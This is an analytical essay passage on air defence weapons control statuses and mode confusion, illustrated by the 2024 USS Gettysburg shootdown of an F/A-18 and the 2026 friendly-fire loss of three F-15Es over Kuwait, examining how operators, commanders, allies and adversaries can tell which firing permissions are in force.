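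### Why loosening is faster than tightening

One reason commanders wait before reversing a setting is that evidence of an attack arrives much faster than evidence that an attack has ended. Suppose that after a raid there is a 50% chance of a second wave, arriving at a random moment in the next hour. One radar contact can reveal it in seconds. If nothing appears for 30 minutes, the chance that a second wave is still coming is 33%, and it drops to 9% only after 54 minutes.

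The two mistakes also differ in how soon their harm appears. If a commander tightens control too early and a missile gets through as a result, the harm is immediate. If he tightens it too late, usually nothing happens, because harm requires a friendly aircraft to come within range of a crew that cannot identify it. He may stay at weapons free through many raids without incident and conclude that doing so carries no risk.

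Procedure adds to the delay, since local commanders may raise the air defence warning condition but not lower it. The Joint Chiefs want forces to have "all clear" procedures for announcing that a warning was false or that the threat has gone, but they do not specify who must certify that the threat has gone, or on what evidence. Their passage on transitions describes how signs of enemy preparations may prompt a move from peace to combat, with warnings that alert commanders and automated weapon systems, but it does not describe the move back.

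An all-clear does not by itself restore weapons tight. If a unit's standing procedure sets the status to weapons free on a red warning, it also needs an instruction to return to weapons tight when the warning ends. Otherwise the status may stay at weapons free after everyone has agreed that the attack is over.

Waiting for the all-clear also tires the crews, and tired crews presumably make more mistakes in identifying aircraft. The Joint Chiefs do not expect crews to stay at high alert indefinitely. A commander can avoid part of this problem by reversing the settings one at a time. He can return to weapons tight before the all-clear, though the crews have to stay at their consoles until it comes. They can then still react quickly to an identified missile but may no longer fire on an unknown aircraft that threatens nobody.

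The rules of engagement are an exception, because subordinate commanders may tighten them without permission. A local commander who suspects an attack is over can therefore limit his unit's fire without waiting for anyone to lower the warning.

### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 fighter that was returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, and narrowly missed a second. Both airmen in the first jet ejected and survived. The US Navy published a redacted version of its command investigation a year later. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, in *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the mistake to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not firmly correct one another.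 Most of the finer detail comes from press accounts of the investigation.

Gettysburg was in charge of the strike group's air defence, but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser had rejoined three days earlier and took no part in planning that day's air strikes on the Houthis, the Yemeni movement then attacking ships in the Red Sea. The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected. A US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* said the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and had reports of more drones in the air.

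Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that people on Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed, when several were still returning. Business Insider adds that there appeared to be confusion over whether the attack had ended. A crew that thinks an attack may still be under way and that no friendly aircraft are in the air will naturally suspect that anything flying towards the ships is hostile. In effect, the crew believed that *F*, the number of friendly aircraft in the earlier comparison of tight and free, was zero, which would make firing on an unknown track seem safe under any formal status.

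### Faulty identification and tired crews

The ship's equipment should have shown that this belief was wrong. Friendly aircraft reply to transponder challenges and also appear on Link 16, the data link through which American ships and aircraft share their positions. Both systems were unreliable. Link 16 had gone down for about three hours that evening. It came back more than two hours before the shots, so that outage was not the immediate cause, but the link had been performing noticeably worse for weeks. The equipment that challenges transponders had several intermittent faults. It sometimes displayed old data and sometimes failed to show replies in Mode 5, an encrypted military mode.

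According to TWZ, the people on watch did not know that the transponder equipment was failing. This made the fault much more dangerous. Suppose working equipment gets a reply from 98% of friendly aircraft and never from an enemy missile. A missing reply then divides the odds that a track is friendly by 50. If the equipment is broken and gets no replies at all, a missing reply is not evidence either way, but a crew that trusts the equipment will still treat it as strong evidence that a friendly aircraft is an enemy missile.

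Other sensors also helped less than usual. The ship had kept its main radar's coverage reduced until shortly before the engagements so that its helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead had problems with its own radar. The Navy later found that the software fault behind the transponder problems also affected other ships. It has spent over $55 million correcting such deficiencies in the Aegis system.

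Fatigue may have contributed, but the published evidence is thin. Business Insider reports that investigators noted it as a possible factor. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes their finding that "physiological and psychological factors" may have made it harder for the watch crew to understand what was happening. Neither account gives the crew's time on duty. The faulty equipment and the belief that every aircraft had landed could explain the mistake without fatigue.

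### Five minutes without an order to stop

Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles between 23:25 and 23:26 GMT, about 02:25 in Yemen, according to Air Force Times. TWZ puts the first shot shortly before 02:00 local time. The crew of the first jet thought the missile was meant for a drone until it turned towards them. The crew of the second jet saw the first missile explode and then, in TWZ's account, saw another leave the ship. The second jet's pilot accelerated with his afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind him.

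Meanwhile, someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. TWZ reports that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. Both accounts can be true if someone other than the captain made those calls.

Most of those five minutes came too late to help either jet, because both missiles had left within about a minute. But an immediate order might have spared the second jet its narrow escape. According to Task & Purpose, investigators concluded that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot, and that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. Since most versions of the SM-2 rely on the ship's radar for the final approach, "hold fire" might have worked even after launch,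 but the press accounts do not say whether anyone tried to stop the missile.

Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but never fired at it, and the accounts do not explain why. If the crew was still treating the aircraft as a missile, it remained in danger as long as nobody ordered them to stop.

An order to stop is most useful when the same mistake threatens several aircraft. In March 2026 Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters while Iran was attacking with aircraft, missiles and drones (CENTCOM, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). CENTCOM, the command responsible for American forces in the Middle East, gave a single time for all three losses, so its announcement doesn't show how far apart the shots were. An order from a higher headquarters might have saved the second and third aircraft if the shots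 were minutes apart, but probably not if they were seconds apart.

### Which settings were in force

The Navy's summary and the press accounts do not state Gettysburg's weapons control status, warning condition or engagement mode. The only specific claim comes from Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an unofficial commentary that relies on unnamed informants. It says the strike group was at "Air Warning Red" and claims that its ships therefore had to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". Those words match the American definition of weapons free, but a red warning does not by itself set that status. Either a separate order or a standing procedure had loosened the status, or the commentary confuses the two settings.

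It is also uncertain whether a return to weapons tight would have saved the jets. Air Force Times reports that they were labelled "unknown", which should have protected them at weapons tight. But investigators found that the crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, and every weapons control status lets a ship defend itself against a missile that directly threatens it. The answer depends on whether the crew thought the missiles were heading for Gettysburg or another ship and, if another ship, whether the crew's orders allowed it to defend that ship.

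Investigators concluded that the captain's decisions to fire were wrong given all the information available to him, even though his equipment was faulty and earlier decisions, some of them outside his control, had limited his options. The Navy relieved him of command in January 2025. It redacted many of the investigation's conclusions, including those on accountability, so outsiders cannot tell whether investigators also faulted anyone for leaving a permissive setting in force too long.

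## Who can tell which setting is in force

Outsiders still do not know which settings USS Gettysburg had in force when it fired on the returning jets. During an engagement, several people need to know the settings. The operator has to know what the console will do next, and the commander has to know whether the units have obeyed. Neighbouring crews and passing pilots need to know who may fire on whom, and an enemy would also want to know this.

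### The operator

An operator can be wrong about a setting even when it is on his own console. In mode confusion, a person acts on a mistaken belief about the machine's mode, and the machine does something he did not intend. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, attributes this to both the user, who has lost track of the mode, and the device, which responds differently to the same input in different modes. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives the example of a universal remote control. Somebody presses the power button to start the DVD player but turns off the television because the remote is still in TV mode. The director whose order to ready the launchers led to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 seems to have made the same kind of mistake.

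Much of the research comes from airliner cockpits. Sarter and Woods (1993) collected three of their papers on cockpit automation in a report for NASA. One is titled "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" Another covers pilots' experience with the flight management computer, and the other describes an experiment on how well pilots understood and kept track of it.

Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode*, argue that each mode added for flexibility gives the person in charge more to learn and monitor, and that designers who add modes without supporting that work create new kinds of error. They base this on studies of pilots in "glass cockpits", where screens have replaced most of the dials.

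An autopilot can also change mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a selected altitude. The pilot's mistake may then be to do nothing. An air defence battery's settings can also change by themselves, when a status expires at a stated time or a broken link puts the battery in cut-off operation.

In 1983 the crew of Korean Air Lines flight 007 probably fell into mode confusion, failing to notice that their autopilot was holding a compass heading instead of following the programmed route. The aircraft drifted into Soviet airspace, where a fighter shot it down and killed all 269 people on board. Cockpits have improved since then, but Barshi writes in a recent article on automation surprises that people still struggle to supervise these systems.

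The usual remedy is to display the mode prominently. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) describes indicator lamps on the flight control panel and green or white text naming the current mode on the pilots' main displays. Another remedy is to give up some flexibility. Aviation Today mentions people who threw away their universal remotes and put up with a separate remote for each device. The fire inhibit switch on Aegis likewise has only one function.

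A Patriot operator could not tell from the label "automatic" alone what the software may do, because that also depends on the weapons control status. He most urgently needs to know whether, if he does nothing, the software will fire on no tracks, hostile tracks, or both hostile and unknown tracks. A display could show this directly, which would be one way to meet Directive 3000.09's requirement for transparent feedback.

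### The commander

A commander knows which status he ordered but may not know which one each unit is applying. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, US forces generally pass the status by voice and chat, not over the tactical data link on which weapon systems exchange tracks. The network can therefore update an aircraft's position on every screen while people pass along the permission to fire on it separately. Each operation's air defence plan and supplementary orders set the details.

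If software applies the status, as it does on a Patriot in automatic mode, an operator must still enter each order and may enter it late, apply it to the wrong class of target, or miss it while busy with a track. If each of 20 units independently has a 1% chance of such a mistake, the chance that at least one has the wrong status after a single order is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

How much a missed order matters depends on the direction of the change. A unit that misses an order to loosen may let an attacker through, while one that misses an order to tighten still treats unknown aircraft as permitted targets. The next order corrects either mistake because it names a status instead of a step up or down, but once an attack is over, that order may be hours away.

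Chat leaves a written record of the order, and a headquarters may record its voice circuits, but neither record shows what the crew entered afterwards. The weapon may keep its own log, but unless it sends its settings over the network, the headquarters has to ask. A commander can't find the mistake just by comparing units, because different weapons and areas can have different statuses, so two batteries with different settings may both be right. A computer could pick out the wrong one only if it also had a list of what each unit should be applying.

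The word "generally" allows exceptions, and newer command networks may send the status digitally, although the 2017 doctrine names no network that does. A digital order would remove the typing mistakes, but the commander still would not know that a unit had missed it because its receiver was off, unless each weapon also reported back its current setting.

Automatic entry would also remove an unintended human check. A person who has to type in "free" can first ask why, but with automatic entry, a false message from a faulty computer or an intruder could loosen control of every weapon on the network at once. A sensible compromise would be to let orders to tighten control take effect automatically but require a person at each weapon to confirm any order to loosen it.

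### Acknowledgement

American doctrine has firmer procedures for a transfer of authority than for a change of status. In the Joint Chiefs' example, an AWACS radar aircraft temporarily takes over a sector commander's function from a ground control centre. The AWACS and the air and surface fire control units under it acknowledge the transfer, and acknowledge again when the ground centre takes the function back. The next higher headquarters also has to announce and acknowledge both changes. The passage on weapons control status has no such requirement, though a plan could add one.

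All this takes time if people do it by voice. With ten fire units in the sector, a transfer needs 13 acknowledgements: one from each unit, one from each of the two controlling elements, and one from the headquarters above. At five seconds each on a shared channel, they take 65 seconds, during which the missile from the earlier examples would fly about 16 km. Computers could complete the transfer in a fraction of a second.

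An acknowledgement may also show only that a crew has received an order. A crew can truthfully confirm at noon that it has received an order for weapons tight starting at 12:05, and then forget to enter it. To be certain that the setting has changed, headquarters needs a report of the setting itself after 12:05.

No number of acknowledgements can make both sides certain that they agree on the setting if the link between them can fail. Suppose a headquarters orders weapons tight and the battery acknowledges. The battery does not know whether its acknowledgement arrived, so it needs one in return. The headquarters then has the same doubt about that message, and so on. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem, after two armies that must attack together but can communicate only through messengers whom the enemy may capture. They have proved that no finite exchange of messages solves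 it.

A commander rarely needs both sides to be certain which setting is in force. After an order to tighten, he can assume that any battery that has not replied is still at weapons free, and route friendly aircraft around it. If the battery did tighten and only its reply was lost, the detour wastes some fuel. After an order to loosen to weapons free, he should assume that a silent battery has loosened when he routes friendly aircraft, but that it has not when he counts the batteries that can stop an unidentified attacker.

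### Neighbouring crews and passing pilots

A crew that knows its neighbour's status can judge how urgently to share what it knows. Suppose one battery has recognised an aircraft as friendly from its route, while the next battery still shows it as unknown. The first crew should call immediately if the second battery is at weapons free, but probably has time to pass the information on if it is at weapons tight. However, the order for weapons free may have gone out on a channel the first crew doesn't monitor. The Joint Chiefs describe the boundaries between units as areas of risk, and want crews to rehearse coordination across them as well as plan it.

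Pilots have less information. They can learn from their orders before takeoff where the weapons free zones are, but they cannot tell from a battery's appearance whether its status has changed since. A military pilot may have a receiver that warns him when a radar is tracking him, but the warning does not reveal the status, because a crew at weapons hold can still track aircraft. Airliners normally carry no such receiver, so their pilots depend on somebody else to close the airspace or pass on a warning.

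### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait shortly after 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the evening of 1 March in Washington. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM called the losses "an apparent friendly fire incident" and attributed them to Kuwaiti air defences.

That description did not identify the weapon, since air defences include fighters as well as missile batteries. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, an early commentary, reported a general consensus that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible. But people familiar with the incident soon said, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, that ground fire was no longer the leading theory and that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*,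 relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single F/A-18 may have launched three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace.

The limited physical evidence is consistent with an attack by a fighter. Images appear to show one F-15E falling without its two tail fins. A former Air Force fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested shots from behind, probably with heat-seeking missiles with fairly small warheads. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* also says that the damage made an air-to-air attack plausible, but that TWZ could not confirm the Journal's report. In June, current and former Air Force officials again named a Kuwaiti F/A-18, this time to the newsletter The High Side, according to MGR Online's *แขวนพระอะไร!พบนักบินF-15Eที่ถูกอิหร่านสอยร่วง*.

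All of these accounts rest on unnamed sources. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, whose tally runs into September 2026, still cites CENTCOM's 2 March report for the three jets, which suggests the investigators had not published a fuller account by then.

None of these accounts gives the Kuwaiti pilot's weapons control status. The closest is Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), a Romanian report that relays the Journal's story at third hand. According to that report, Kuwaiti forces were on maximum alert and the F-15Es were declared hostile when they appeared on radar. If that is right, both weapons tight and weapons free would have permitted the shots.

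Nobody can work out the weapons control status from the shots alone. Under weapons free, a mistaken pilot could have fired at aircraft he could not identify; under weapons tight, at aircraft he thought were hostile; and under weapons hold, at aircraft he believed were attacking him or that a controller had ordered him to engage.

Identification should have protected the jets under any of these. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that both types of aircraft carry transponders for telling friend from foe. It is unclear whether the American transponders were on. The former fighter pilot said that a pilot who gets no friendly reply should then identify the aircraft by sight, and that a silent transponder does not justify firing without signs of hostile intent. His last point applies only if the rules of engagement depended on the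 aircraft's conduct. If Kuwait had declared Iranian aircraft hostile, a pilot who mistook an F-15E for one would not have needed signs of hostile intent before firing.

A video described in The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) seems to show the F/A-18 attacking from so close that its pilot could probably have recognised the F-15E. If the video is genuine, the attack may have been deliberate. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* calls that possible on the evidence but hard to believe. Short range does not prove intent, since the American pilots who shot down two Black Hawks in 1994 had looked at their targets and still misidentified them. The Kuwaitis also had reason to be nervous, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before.

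The F-15E crews may have had no way to learn what Kuwaiti pilots were permitted to shoot at that morning. The Joint Chiefs want the area air defence commander to arrange, where applicable, for warnings to pass to and from host nations and allies, but that passage does not mention the weapons control status. Two allies could therefore warn each other of incoming drones without knowing each other's status. It is unknown whether this happened over Kuwait. Kuwait's military later said that the two sides had taken "joint technical measures", but did not describe them.

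Even a shared command may not be enough. On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 went down off Oman. *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026) reports that people familiar with the initial review believed another American fighter had hit it. CENTCOM said only that the cause was under investigation, and President Trump said a fault in the aircraft was possible.

### The adversary

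An enemy's satellites or listening posts might detect some of a force's preparations, such as batteries moving, alert aircraft launching or radars going quiet. The Joint Chiefs recommend deception, so some of these signs may be false. A switch from semi-automatic to automatic mode produces no comparable signs, because the vehicles stay where they are, the radar can transmit as before, and the crew remains at its consoles.

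An enemy would learn little about the battery's mode by timing its reactions. In the earlier example, a quick crew in semi-automatic mode launched 30 seconds after detection, ten seconds after the track became a permitted target. In automatic mode with a ten-second override time, the launch would also come at about 30 seconds. An enemy testing the battery with drones might eventually notice that launch times vary less in automatic mode, but he would need many drones, and the crew could change the override time between tests.

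Inspections have a similar limit. Suppose two countries agreed not to use automatic mode near their border. An inspector with full access could tell whether the software had such a mode and whether it matched an approved copy, but not which mode the crew would use the next day, because changing it takes seconds. Removing the interceptors from the launchers would be much easier to verify, since anyone watching would have time to see the crew put them back. Few countries would let a rival, who might find weaknesses, study their code.

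Logs are more useful after an incident. Fogarty could compare the Vincennes crew's memories with the ship's computer records, and a log of settings could likewise show that a battery was in automatic mode when it fired. It could also show that an operator pressed the engage button two seconds after a label appeared, but not what he believed at the time. A log from the 2003 F/A-18 incident might have recorded the launchers going to ready, but not that the director meant this only as preparation.

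A country could also alter its logs before releasing them. One safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone edits the file. Each day the country could add random data to the log, so that nobody could guess the contents from the code, and send the code to a neutral body. If it later released the log and the random data, outsiders could recompute the code and check whether anyone had changed the log since that day. This would not protect them against a battery that recorded false settings or a country that refused to release the log.
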